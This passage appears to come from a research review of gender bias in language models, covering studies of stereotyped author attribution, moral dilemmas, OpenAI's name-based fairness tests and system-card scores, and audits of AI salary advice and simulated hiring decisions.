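For the first three, the researchers wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a schoolchild, with spelling mistakes. One sentence in each pair fitted a stereotype about girls, such as loving ballet, and the other a stereotype about boys, such as loving football. In three of the pairs, the child's gender was explicit. They asked each model to imagine a writer and give a name, age and gender, ten times per sentence, each time in a new chat. They asked indirectly because the model refused to answer when asked outright whether a girl or a boy had written the sentence.

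They counted a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary writer as 0.5, and calculated how far the answers were from the stereotype:

I = average of |stereotypical answer − model's answer|

A score of 0 means the model always gave the stereotypical answer, and a score of 1 means it always gave the opposite one.

| Model | Sentences with feminine stereotypes | Sentences with masculine stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
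| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 |

All three models almost always attributed feminine-sounding sentences to a girl, but they also often did so with masculine-sounding ones. GPT-3.5 attributed the football sentence to a girl all ten times. It even gave a female writer nine times out of ten for a child who had drawn "themselves" as a boy with blond curls. When the researchers questioned these nine answers, the model gave diversity as a reason for five. The asymmetry was smaller in GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

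Fulgu and Capraro think the likely cause is human feedback during training, which may have encouraged models to place women in traditionally male roles but not men in traditionally female ones. The mentions of diversity fit this, though a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence. Some of the asymmetry may also be accurate, since it's probably more common for a girl to play football than for a boy to want a new skirt, but the child who drew a boy is harder to explain this way. The study has no human benchmark to show how much of the asymmetry is accurate.

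The four experiments on moral dilemmas used GPT-4. Fulgu and Capraro asked it whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-4 answered 1 all 50 times for harassing a woman, rating it less acceptable than harassing a man (3.34 on average) or sacrificing one person (3.61). Abuse produced a similar gender difference, but torture produced almost none, which the researchers attribute to torture being less prominent in debates about gender equality. In another experiment, GPT-4 gave ratings between 6 and 7 when a woman used violence against a man for the same purpose, and between 1 and 2 when a man used it against a woman.

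These dilemmas test how a model judges harm to women, not how it acts when playing a woman in a salary negotiation. Still, they show that gender bias in GPT-4 could favor either gender, depending on the task. If something similar happened when GPT-4 played Ms. Olson, she might ask for more money more often than Mr. Olson. Whether that would reverse the real gender difference or roughly match it depends on the human benchmark.

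### Asking a model directly

Fulgu and Capraro found gender differences in GPT-4's answers only when gender was a detail in a dilemma about something else. The differences disappeared when they asked it directly to rank moral violations, so the direct question alone would not have revealed the bias.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) found a related mismatch in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told the models that a man and a woman worked at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked how likely it was that the man was the doctor. They then added that one of the two had recently performed surgery and asked again.

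Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the correct answer:

odds after the news = odds before the news × (chance that a doctor performs surgery ÷ chance that a nurse does)

As an invented example, suppose the odds that the woman is the doctor are 3 to 7, and that doctors are 20 times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. If she performed surgery, the odds that she is the doctor become 60 to 7, or a chance of about 90%. In the study, both models came close to the answers that their own estimates implied, much as 294 people had in an earlier experiment. The models were more rigid than people, however, and in at least 99% of trials they put a nurse's chance of performing surgery at exactly zero.

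The researchers also asked the models to judge a person who had used gender to estimate who was the doctor. Both models criticized this person's competence and morality more strongly than people had, even though GPT-4o had used gender in the same way.

Using gender in this way may be statistically correct, so the first half of the result isn't necessarily a fault. But because the model's statements don't match its behavior, interviewing it may not be a reliable way to check a simulation. GPT-4o might say that it is wrong to assume women are less likely to negotiate, and then have Ms. Olson accept the first offer more often than Mr. Olson. A researcher would have to run the simulation with both names to find this.

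### How OpenAI tests ChatGPT with users' names

*Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's own main test, concerns fairness toward the user, which it calls first-person fairness. It contrasts this with third-person fairness, which concerns people whom an institution uses AI to make decisions about. These two categories cover the model advising a user and evaluating other people, but not simulating a person such as Ms. Olson.

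The test is an audit study, an experiment that sends otherwise identical requests differing only in a cue such as gender and compares the answers. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take a request that someone has sent to ChatGPT.
2. ChatGPT answers it for a user with a typically male name, such as John, and again for a user with a typically female name, such as Amanda.
3. GPT-4o acts as the rater. It compares the two answers without knowing which name produced which, and judges whether the difference would amount to a harmful stereotype if one answer had gone to a woman and the other to a man.
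4. The researchers combine the ratings across many requests. Because a model does the rating, they don't have to read private chats.
5. Human raters judge a set of public chats, and the researchers compare their ratings with GPT-4o's.

Two answers to the same request can differ by chance, even if the name stays the same. Some of these differences will happen to look like stereotypes. The full paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), therefore uses a net score:

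net score = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that would fit one if the names were swapped

If 5 pairs in 1,000 fit a stereotype and 4 in 1,000 would fit one with the names swapped, the net score is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. Chance differences should be equally common in both directions and cancel out.

OpenAI found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, though the rate reached about 1% in some domains on older models. Answer quality did not depend on the gender or race that a user's name suggested. Long, open-ended tasks produced the most stereotypes. The highest rate was above 2%, for "Write a story" on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Users with female names also got stories with female main characters more often, a difference some of them might like.

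Unlike the outside studies, the paper compares models before and after reinforcement learning, which is part of the later stage of training. Bias was 3 to 12 times smaller afterward. This is fairly good evidence that such training reduces stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers to its users, but it may not do the same for characters the model plays.

For gender, GPT-4o agreed with the human raters more than 90% of the time. They could still have disagreed in nearly 10% of cases, and the effect that OpenAI wanted to measure was about a hundred times rarer than that. Random mistakes by the rater shouldn't matter much, because they cancel in the net score just as chance differences do. But if GPT-4o consistently failed to recognize a certain stereotype, perhaps because it had learned the same one, the test would miss it in every model. OpenAI also acknowledges that the study covered mostly English-language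 text, two genders and common US names, and that it could not measure the influence of anything users reveal about themselves apart from their names.

A low average can also hide a large bias in one kind of request. GPT-4o mini had a very low score in OpenAI's test, but it was also one of the models Sorokovikova and colleagues tested when they found that salary suggestions were often substantially lower for women. These results are compatible because salary questions are a small part of what people ask ChatGPT, and stating one's gender outright is a stronger cue than having a female name. A rater that compares only one pair of answers at a time may also miss a difference of several thousand dollars, since two answers to the same person could differ by that much.

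### Scores in the system cards

OpenAI said in 2024 that the method had become part of its standard tests for new models. It has since published some results in system cards, the documents in which a developer reports a model's safety and bias tests at release. The test in these cards is a harder version of the original. The user first gives a name, for example Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o still rates the answers.

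OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias on them. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by 10 to estimate the difference in biased answers between male and female names in normal use. Lower values of this estimate, which OpenAI calls harm_overall, are better.

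| Model | harm_overall |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (thinking) | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 0.00997 |
| GPT-5.4 (thinking) | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

The score fell by about 30% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, then rose by about 27% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two. There is no clear trend in the four scores, so they are little evidence that each new model is less biased than the last.

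GPT-5.5's score is about 1.1%, roughly ten times the 0.1% that OpenAI reported for older models in 2024. The difference probably comes from how the scores were produced rather than from greater bias in GPT-5.5. The 2024 score came from a broad range of real requests, whereas GPT-5.5's came from deliberately difficult prompts, which gave a score of about 11% that was then divided by 10. Showing the two kinds of score on the same graph would be misleading.

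The choice of prompts also limits this test. If GPT-5.5 has a new bias in requests that GPT-4o mini handled well, the test is unlikely to find it. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a program that addresses this problem by repeatedly changing its questions and exploring new subjects according to where a model's answers look biased. For gender, the search led to subjects such as parental care. The program can also replace an explicit mention of gender with a first name. A similar search that started from salary questions might find the wordings that make a model treat Ms. and Mr. Olson most differently.

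Less public information is available for models after GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, describes the same test and metric for the three GPT-5.6 models but gives the scores only in a chart, without comment. In August, OpenAI put updated versions of two of these models into ChatGPT, one of them as the new default for non-paying users. The table of contents of the accompanying card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), lists no bias test.

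OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has no section on bias. Earlier cards had one between the sections on alignment and on preparedness for severe risks, where the new card has a long section on monitoring the model's reasoning. OpenAI may well still run the bias test without giving it a separate section. But researchers who want to use GPT-6 Astra to simulate job seekers can't simply extrapolate its score from those of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

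### From a bias score to a simulated woman

Even a complete series of scores on OpenAI's test would be weak evidence of how a model simulates Ms. Olson, because the name in that test belongs to the user rather than to a character. A model could write equally good fairy tales for users named Ashley and Brian and still have a female character accept a low offer more often than a male one.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues more broadly for testing each use separately. It notes that little is still known about how development decisions affect a model's fairness in later uses, and recommends that the organizations that deploy a model evaluate it themselves, because they are closer to its users. The same reasoning applies to researchers who run simulations, because they know the exact prompt and model snapshot and can compare the answers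 with a human study that matches their question.

Researchers could use most of OpenAI's method to test for gender bias in simulated pay negotiations. They would vary the character's name instead of the user's, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and record whether the character asks for more money. A program can count the answers, so they wouldn't need a rater. However, they shouldn't adopt OpenAI's goal of a score near zero.

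To see why, suppose simulated men ask for more with probability m and simulated women with probability w, and that the researcher pairs them at random. A pair fits the stereotype that women don't ask if the man asks and the woman doesn't, which happens with probability m(1 − w). It fits the stereotype with the names swapped if the woman asks and the man doesn't, which happens with probability w(1 − m). If the rater counts every such pair, the net score is:

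m(1 − w) − w(1 − m) = m − w

This is the simulated gender gap. A model that exactly reproduced the raw gap among the Australian employees would get a net score of 9%, about 90 times the average OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in 2024. A model that erased the gap would get a perfect 0%. A model that faithfully simulated the business school graduates would score −10%, because women in that group negotiated more often than men.

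## Audits of the salary advice given to women and men

Someone with a job offer can ask a chatbot how much to request. If it suggests a lower figure to Ms. Olson than to Mr. Olson, she may ask for less than he does without learning that their advice differed. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested for such differences with 86,000 requests in two audit studies. In both, men received higher salary recommendations than women with the same qualifications.

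### Recommended salaries

For the first study, the researchers modeled their requests on those of mid-career and senior professionals who had used an AI negotiation coach in executive courses at two US universities. Each request said little about the user beyond gender, age (35 or 45) and job (marketing manager, computer and information systems manager, or management consultant). Across 6,000 requests, the average recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men than for women, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of job and age.

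Suppose Ms. Olson followed this advice and her pay was lower than Mr. Olson's by the full difference. If both then got raises of 3% a year, she would earn about $27,600 less than him over ten years. The real loss would probably be smaller, because employers don't grant every request in full and not everyone follows a chatbot's advice. Born and colleagues didn't test how users respond to the advice.

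The researchers preregistered the second study, committing to their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. This time only a first name and matching pronouns indicated the candidate's gender, and all the names were typical of White Americans. Four models each received 20,000 requests: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All four recommended higher salaries for men, by an average of $5,820. The gap was $1,594 in Llama and $15,915 in Claude. Without Claude, the average would be about $2,500, so Born and colleagues sensibly put more weight on the individual models' gaps than on the average.

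These figures suggest that GPT-5.4-mini, the only OpenAI model in the second study, recommended between about $1,600 and $4,200 more for men. Each model received the same number of requests, so the four gaps should add up to about four times the average, or $23,280. Subtracting Llama's and Claude's gaps leaves about $5,771 for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini together. Llama's gap of $1,594 was the smallest of the four, so GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini must each have a gap of at least that much, which leaves at most about $4,177 for the other.

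The models also suggested a wider salary range to men than to women. GPT-5.4-mini's lowest and highest recommended figures were an average of $57,618 apart for men and $55,093 apart for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as encouraging men to consider a broader set of outcomes. Part of the difference may follow from men's higher targets, if the model sets its limits as a percentage of the target.

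### Flexible work for women, shares for men

Pay scales are increasingly public, but employers often settle terms like remote work case by case. Born and colleagues argue that biased advice about such terms is therefore harder to notice. In their first study, they extracted 139,151 suggested terms from the models' answers, or about 23 per answer. Standard items such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for women and men. But 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men, and 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, although the prompts contained no information about children or family life.

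In the second study, the models ranked a fixed list of 25 terms from highest to lowest priority for each candidate. The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a high rank are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one, and the ratio compares the two genders:

odds ratio = odds of a high rank for women ÷ odds of a high rank for men

A ratio above 1 means that the models gave the term higher priority for women. To illustrate each ratio, the last column of the table supposes that a model puts the term in the top half of the list for 50% of men and shows the corresponding percentage for women.

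| Term | Odds ratio | Top half for women, if 50% for men |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 42% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 | 38% |

Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men, and only wellness programs showed no significant difference. These counts may overstate how many terms are affected by gender bias, because when one item in a ranking moves up, others have to move down. If a model raised remote work and parental leave for women and had no other bias, the remaining terms would still rank slightly lower for women than for men. With 80,000 rankings, even a slight drop can be statistically significant. This may be the only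 reason some of the 14 terms ranked higher for men, though it is less likely to explain differences as large as those for equity and relocation.

Born and colleagues also asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with the traditional roles of breadwinner and caregiver. The terms that people linked to caregiving were mostly the ones that the models prioritized for women. The rank correlation was −0.71, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect match. It is negative because one scale gives high scores to caregiving and the other to priority for men. The relationship is strong, but its exact strength is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45). More requests to the models would hardly narrow that interval, because the correlation is based on just 25 terms.

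### What if the models are right about women?

One objection is that the models' predictions are accurate. Women may on average care more about flexibility and men more about pay. If so, putting remote work near the top of a woman's list is a reasonable guess when the prompt gives almost no information about her except her gender.

Born and colleagues reply that accuracy wouldn't settle the matter. A woman who has said nothing about her wishes may not share the average woman's, and treating her as if she did is what economists call statistical discrimination. They also point out that preferences depend partly on circumstances, such as who expects to look after the children, and cite research suggesting that gender differences in preferences for family-friendly terms shrink when people know the long-term cost to their pay. Advice based on existing preferences could therefore help preserve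 them.

I think of a human career coach here as the natural comparison: a good one would ask the client what she wanted.

 The reply is persuasive for a model in the adviser's role, because a chatbot could ask the same question before ranking anything.

The correlation of −0.71 does not show whether the models' guesses are accurate, because the 500 raters said which terms they associated with caregivers, not which terms women want. Models that had learned a stereotype would be expected to produce this correlation, but so would models that had learned real preferences that happen to match the stereotype. Comparing the rankings with what real candidates ask for would help to separate these explanations.

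The objection is weaker for salaries. A woman may well prefer flexible hours, but few people prefer lower pay for its own sake. Employers do make lower first offers to women on average, so a defender of the models could say that they are predicting those offers. But a woman who aims for the lower figure helps to make the prediction come true, and on one hiring platform the pay gap closed after women saw the typical range and raised their requests. It also isn't clear that women would ask for less without the advice, since experiments with people have found that women request less in some settings but not significantly less in others.

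Accuracy matters more to a researcher who wants a model to simulate Ms. Olson, and an odds ratio of 2.32 for remote work might be right for that purpose.

Born and colleagues can't tell from their results where the differences come from. They could come from the training text, the ratings used in later training, hidden instructions to the model, or the way software samples its answers. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to give each gender the advice it will like, but say their design can't establish this.

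### Earlier audits of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) had found similar biases in GPT-4 two years earlier. For *What's in a Name?*, they wrote 42 prompt templates that asked for advice about a named person, in situations such as negotiating over a car or predicting an election, and changed only the name. Names common among Black women led to the worst outcomes. When the user wanted to buy something, GPT-4 suggested much lower first offers if the seller's name was common among women or Black people. In the hiring prompts, the user was an employer asking what salary to offer.

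Including a number relevant to the decision could counteract the biases. For a salary offer, one such number would be the candidate's previous pay, but then a woman who earned less than a man in her last job would carry the difference into the next one.

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) tested advice to both sides of a negotiation. In June 2024, the researchers sent 98,800 prompts to each of four OpenAI models. The user was a recent graduate about to join Google as a program manager in the San Francisco Bay Area in half of the prompts, and the hiring manager in the other half. Both asked for an opening offer as a single dollar figure. The researchers varied the graduate's pronouns, university and major.

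The table gives the average recommendation for "he" minus the average for "she". A negative number means that "she" got the higher figure.

| Model | Advice to the employee | Advice to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | $847 | $331 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | $783 | −$339 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | $1,324 | $132 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | $809 | −$551 |

All four gaps in the advice to employees were statistically significant, and none of the gaps in the advice to employers met the researchers' threshold. The gender cue changed along with the role, so these results do not establish that the models favor men only when they advise employees. The hiring manager mentioned the graduate's gender in passing ("She has a bachelor's degree"), whereas the graduate declared it in a separate sentence ("My pronouns are…"). Few people include such a sentence in a question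 about salary, and a model may associate it with more than gender.

When employees left the sentence out, GPT-4o recommended $1,452 less than it did to "he" users and $644 less than it did to "she" users. On average, then, a woman who hid her gender this way would not have received a higher recommendation.

Gender was also one of the weaker influences on the models' answers. GPT-4o recommended about $20,000 more to employees than GPT-4 Turbo did. GPT-4o also recommended $5,198 more for a Harvard degree than when no university was named, and $10,218 less for a literature major than when no major was named. A degree from Hogwarts, the fictional school in the Harry Potter books, added $2,191, more than twice the gap between "he" and "she" in GPT-4o's advice to employees. These differences give job seekers good reason not to rely on such a model, regardless of its gender bias.

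Geiger and colleagues tested one job at one company, and they acknowledge that even a subtle change to the prompt might have changed the results. They don't claim to have shown that the models are biased in general, but they think anyone who wants to use a model for this purpose should now assume that it is biased and audit that particular use.

In advice to job candidates, the gap was $809 in GPT-4o and somewhere between $1,600 and $4,200 in GPT-5.4-mini, so the problem didn't end with GPT-4o. But the three audits don't show whether OpenAI's models have become fairer over time. The prompts also differed in their jobs, gender cues and amount of detail, so the change may have little to do with the models.

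### Small gaps in very large samples

Geiger and colleagues paid $107.60 for their 395,200 queries. At that price, researchers can easily collect enough answers to make very small gaps statistically significant.

A gap is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. If the answers for each gender have a standard deviation of s, and there are n answers per gender, a gap is significant at the usual 5% level when it exceeds roughly:

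1.96 × s × √(2 ÷ n)

Born and colleagues' margin of error implies that s, the standard deviation of the recommended salaries, was about $20,000 in their second study, after adjusting for differences such as model and job. With 30 answers per gender, a gap would have to exceed about $10,100 to be statistically significant. They collected 10,000 per gender from each model, which lowers the threshold to about $550. With a million per gender, it would be about $55. Statistical significance in samples this large is good evidence that a gap isn't due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the gap is large enough to matter.

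Cohen's d is a better measure of size. It divides the gap between the average recommendations for men and women by the standard deviation, and it ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 across the four models. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman about 54% of the time when d is 0.14 and about 65% of the time when d is 0.56.

A small average gap can also mean noticeably worse advice for a few women and no difference for the rest. The models in Geiger and colleagues' audit tended to answer in steps of $5,000, so GPT-4o's average gap of $809 could arise if it told about one woman in six to request $5,000 less and gave the others the same figures as men.

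A strict significance threshold can make a real gap look like no gap. Geiger and colleagues corrected their results for 48 comparisons and then required a p-value below 0.0005, a hundred times stricter than the usual 0.05. In GPT-4o's advice to employers, the gap of $551 in favor of women missed this threshold, but its corrected p-value was about 0.006, which most researchers would call significant. The gap was also about two-thirds as large as the one in favor of men in GPT-4o's advice to employees. GPT-4o may therefore have slightly favored women when it advised employers, and it would be wrong to say that it treated women and men equally.

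### The $280,000 and $400,000 example

The best-known figures on this subject come from news reports about the study by Sorokovikova and colleagues. The Next Web (2025) reported that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, recommended a salary request of $280,000 for a woman and $400,000 for an otherwise identical man. TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* described the applicant as a medical specialist in Denver. Macao News quoted co-author Ivan Yamshchikov as saying that a two-letter difference in the prompt changed the advice by $120,000 a year.

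However, Sorokovikova and colleagues don't list o3 among the models in their paper. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B, and used Llama 3.1 8B for an additional check. The paper's opening example, advice to a woman and a man about a senior job in medicine, came from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reports may have named the wrong model, or Yamshchikov may have tried o3 separately. Either way, the example isn't a finding from the study about an OpenAI model. Birchtree's blog post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* also compared the coverage with the paper and found the reporting questionable.

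Even an accurate report of two answers would be weak evidence, because a model may give different figures when it receives the same request twice. Sorokovikova and colleagues therefore sent each salary request 30 times. The user was applying for one of ten jobs, a junior or senior post in business administration, engineering, law, medicine or social sciences.

For each model, the audit compared 100 pairs of personas. Only ten pairs compared a woman with a man, one for each job. The other 90 compared ethnic groups or types of migrant. So at most ten of the 21 significant differences in GPT-4o mini's advice can be about gender, and there may be far fewer. The 21 differences are good evidence that personal details affect GPT-4o mini's salary advice, but they don't measure gender bias.

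The differences were most consistent when the researchers combined several details. They compared a "male Asian expatriate" with a "female Hispanic refugee" for each of the ten jobs in all four models, and the man received significantly higher salary recommendations in 35 of the 40 comparisons. Few users would mention all of these details in one request, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could gradually learn them. The personas differ in ethnicity and migration status as well as gender, so the result doesn't show how much gender contributed.

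In the study's test of models playing a persona, by contrast, gender made little difference to GPT-4o mini's accuracy. Across 1,800 multiple-choice questions, it gave 1,263 correct answers as a woman and 1,256 as a man. The largest difference in any of the 18 subjects was in physics, where it got 56 out of 100 right as a woman and 61 as a man, but this wasn't statistically significant. Gender could matter much more in deciding whether Ms. Olson should ask for more money, because that question, unlike the multiple-choice ones, has no correct answer.

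The models' leniency toward women's answers, including wrong ones, is harder to explain. Sorokovikova and colleagues suspect that flawed training has made models more agreeable toward groups that stereotypes usually disadvantage. If so, the same model could grade a woman's answers too leniently and still recommend too low a salary for her.

### How a low stereotype score can hide a pay gap

OpenAI's test of first-person fairness found harmful stereotypes in only about 0.1% of cases. However, its rater compares one pair of answers at a time, and few of the requests concern salaries. A worked example shows how large a pay gap such a test could miss.

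If a model's salary recommendations average $3,000 more for men, with a standard deviation of $20,000 for each gender, a randomly chosen recommendation for a man will be higher than one for a woman about 54% of the time.

Suppose the rater flags a pair only when the figures differ by at least $60,000. The man's figure would be higher by that much in about 2.2% of pairs, and the woman's in about 1.3%. OpenAI's net score is the difference between the two, 0.9 percentage points. If salary questions made up 1% of the requests in the test, they would add 0.009 percentage points to the overall score. A model could therefore give men consistently higher salary advice and still get a score close to zero.

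An audit that averages the dollar figures would easily find this gap. With 10,000 answers per gender, it would measure the $3,000 difference to within about $550.

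## Audits of simulated employers and invented workers

To simulate all of Ms. Olson's negotiation, a researcher also needs a simulated employer to make the $100,000 offer, and may want a model to invent the rest of the company, including her colleagues' pay. In these roles, models often give women and men equal or nearly equal pay, and many models favor women in hiring.

### The model as hiring manager

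Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, told seven models to act as a hiring manager. They used 120 real, anonymized résumés, five from each of 24 fields. They asked the models three separate questions about each candidate: how qualified the person was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire them when places were limited, and what total annual pay to offer. They presented every résumé under 25 common female names and 25 common male names. In a second set of requests, they used gender-neutral names such as Jordan, followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them".

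On average, the models hired women about 14% more often than men with identical résumés. They also tended to rate women as more qualified, but most models offered women less money. An earlier MIT poster, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo's *On Bias in Large Language Models*, reported the same pattern.

However, the finding that models pay women less doesn't hold for the GPT-4 family or for Google's Gemini. The model that the researchers call GPT-4 was a January 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo, which they ran only on the names with pronouns because of its cost. The table gives GPT-4's p-values, for which the usual threshold for significance is 0.05. The published hiring figures don't separate women from non-binary candidates, but the other two columns compare women with men.

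| Prompt | Hiring | Qualification | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.052 | 0.037 | 0.16 |
| With reasons | 0.38 | 0.046 | 0.69 |
| With a fairness statement | 0.16 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
| With both | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 Turbo rated women and men differently under all four prompts, but there is no clear evidence that it paid them differently. "Rated higher yet offered less" is therefore a poor description of GPT-4 Turbo, though it fits several older or smaller models in the study.

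Even in the other models, the pay gap was modest. The largest was in Mistral's offers to consultants, where it offered women 89 cents for each dollar it offered men. Across all fields combined, the gap was under 3 cents. Gerszberg and colleagues point out that this is much smaller than the US gap of 16 cents among full-time workers. But the US figure compares people with different jobs and careers, whereas the models saw identical résumés.

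Real first offers are a better benchmark. In the large US dataset described earlier, women's first offers were 5.5% lower than men's after detailed adjustments, while male and female MIT graduates who joined the same employer got equal base salaries. A simulated gap of 3% falls between these results. GPT-4 Turbo's apparent lack of a gap would match the MIT result, at least for base pay, but would erase the gap found in the large dataset.

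### Prompts that ask for fairness

Gerszberg and colleagues tried two ways of reducing bias in simulated employers, but neither worked consistently, alone or combined. One was to ask the models for their reasons. The other was to add a sentence about the company's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion, with an instruction to evaluate everyone fairly.

In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the fairness sentence seems to have backfired. With female and male names, the p-value for the difference in hiring fell from about 0.01 to less than 10⁻¹⁸. The researchers sent a similar number of requests each time, so a fall that large almost certainly means a wider gap. The mention of diversity may have led the model to favor women. Asking the models for reasons also made them less likely to hire anyone, by 15% with the gendered names and 26% with the pronouns.

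The way the study scores bias makes smaller changes hard to interpret:

bias score = average of (1 − p) across pairs of genders

If a model treats two groups exactly alike, a standard test is about equally likely to give any p-value between 0 and 1, so Gerszberg and colleagues' score would average about 0.5 and vary by chance. They instead expected an unbiased model to have p-values near 1 and therefore a score near 0. For GPT-4 Turbo's pay offers to women and men, 1 − p was 0.84 with the basic prompt, 0.31 with reasons and 0.94 with both changes, although none of the three pay gaps was statistically significant. Comparing the size of the pay gap under each prompt would have been more informative.

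*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence because it measures how far the scores moved. The researchers put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format, gave each one 12 female and 12 male names, and had five models score the candidates from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The gap was largest in GPT-4o, at 0.38 standard deviations of the difference within pairs. Instructing GPT-4o in Japanese to disregard names and gender reduced the gap only to 0.29. In Llama 3.3, the gap rose slightly with that instruction.

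Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect. It also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests, because the software that replaced names with a placeholder conflicted with the model's safety filter. An employer could probably fix the refusals. But a researcher studying how employers treat Ms. Olson can't remove her name, because nothing else distinguishes her from Mr. Olson.

### Callbacks

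In hiring audits, the direction of the bias has varied between models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted a method that economists use on real employers. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real US job postings and asked each model, acting as a hiring manager, whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen. The model could answer only "yes" or "no". Each model judged 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman who differed only in name.

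| Model | Gap in callbacks, men minus women (points) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +1.92 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.85 | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.11 | 7.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men, GPT-4o mini favored women, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 newer models in the study favored women. Gao and colleagues suggest that training first overcorrected the old bias and then became more precise. That fits the three OpenAI models, but the study's evidence for the old bias comes only from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its one model from 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favored women in some other hiring tests.

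A model with no average gender gap can still change its decision when the name changes. The last column shows that GPT-5.4-mini did so in about one pair in 14, more often than GPT-4o mini, but the changes went in both directions about equally often. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so random word choice should explain few of these changes. Some may reflect associations with particular names rather than gender, but a simulated employer that reverses its decision because of a name is still a noisy substitute for a real one.

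Other audits have found bias both for and against women. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarizes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés in which leading models favored women and disadvantaged Black men. In *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), an older test of GPT-3.5, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues found that the model gave women lower scores for male-dominated jobs.

The order in which a prompt names two candidates can affect a model's choice more than their gender does. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) showed each of six small open-weight models 332,044 Indian job ads and asked whether to interview Mr. X or Ms. X, who were equally qualified. Ministral chose almost entirely by the order of "Mr." and "Ms.", picking the woman 1.4% of the time in one order and 99.9% in the other. Llama 3.1 picked her about 41% of the time in either order.

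The personality that a researcher gives the simulated employer also affects how often it chooses women. Llama 3.1 chose women 11% of the time when the prompt described a disagreeable person, and more than 95% of the time when it described someone very open to new experiences. These figures come from small open-weight models and may not apply to OpenAI's. But researchers who add a personality to make the simulation more realistic should check how it changes the gender gap.

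### The missing pay gap

By 2024, researchers had found much smaller pay gaps in models than in the US labor market. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 to recommend salaries for candidates with 320 different first names. Some requests included only a name and an occupation, and others added a short biography without gendered wording.

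| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 | US data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap without biography | 0.14% | 0.42% | 13.03% |
| Average gap with biography | 0.40% | 1.01% | 13.03% |

These figures average the size of the gap across 16 occupations, regardless of which gender earned more. Nghiem and colleagues expected the biographies to reduce the gaps, but the gaps were larger when biographies were included. A more detailed persona prompt may therefore not always reduce gender bias.

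The models also preferred women in hiring. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to choose one of eight candidates, two from each of four racial groups, White women were the most frequent choice in 28 of 40 occupations. But when given biographies, it offered women slightly lower pay than men in most of the occupations where the difference was significant.

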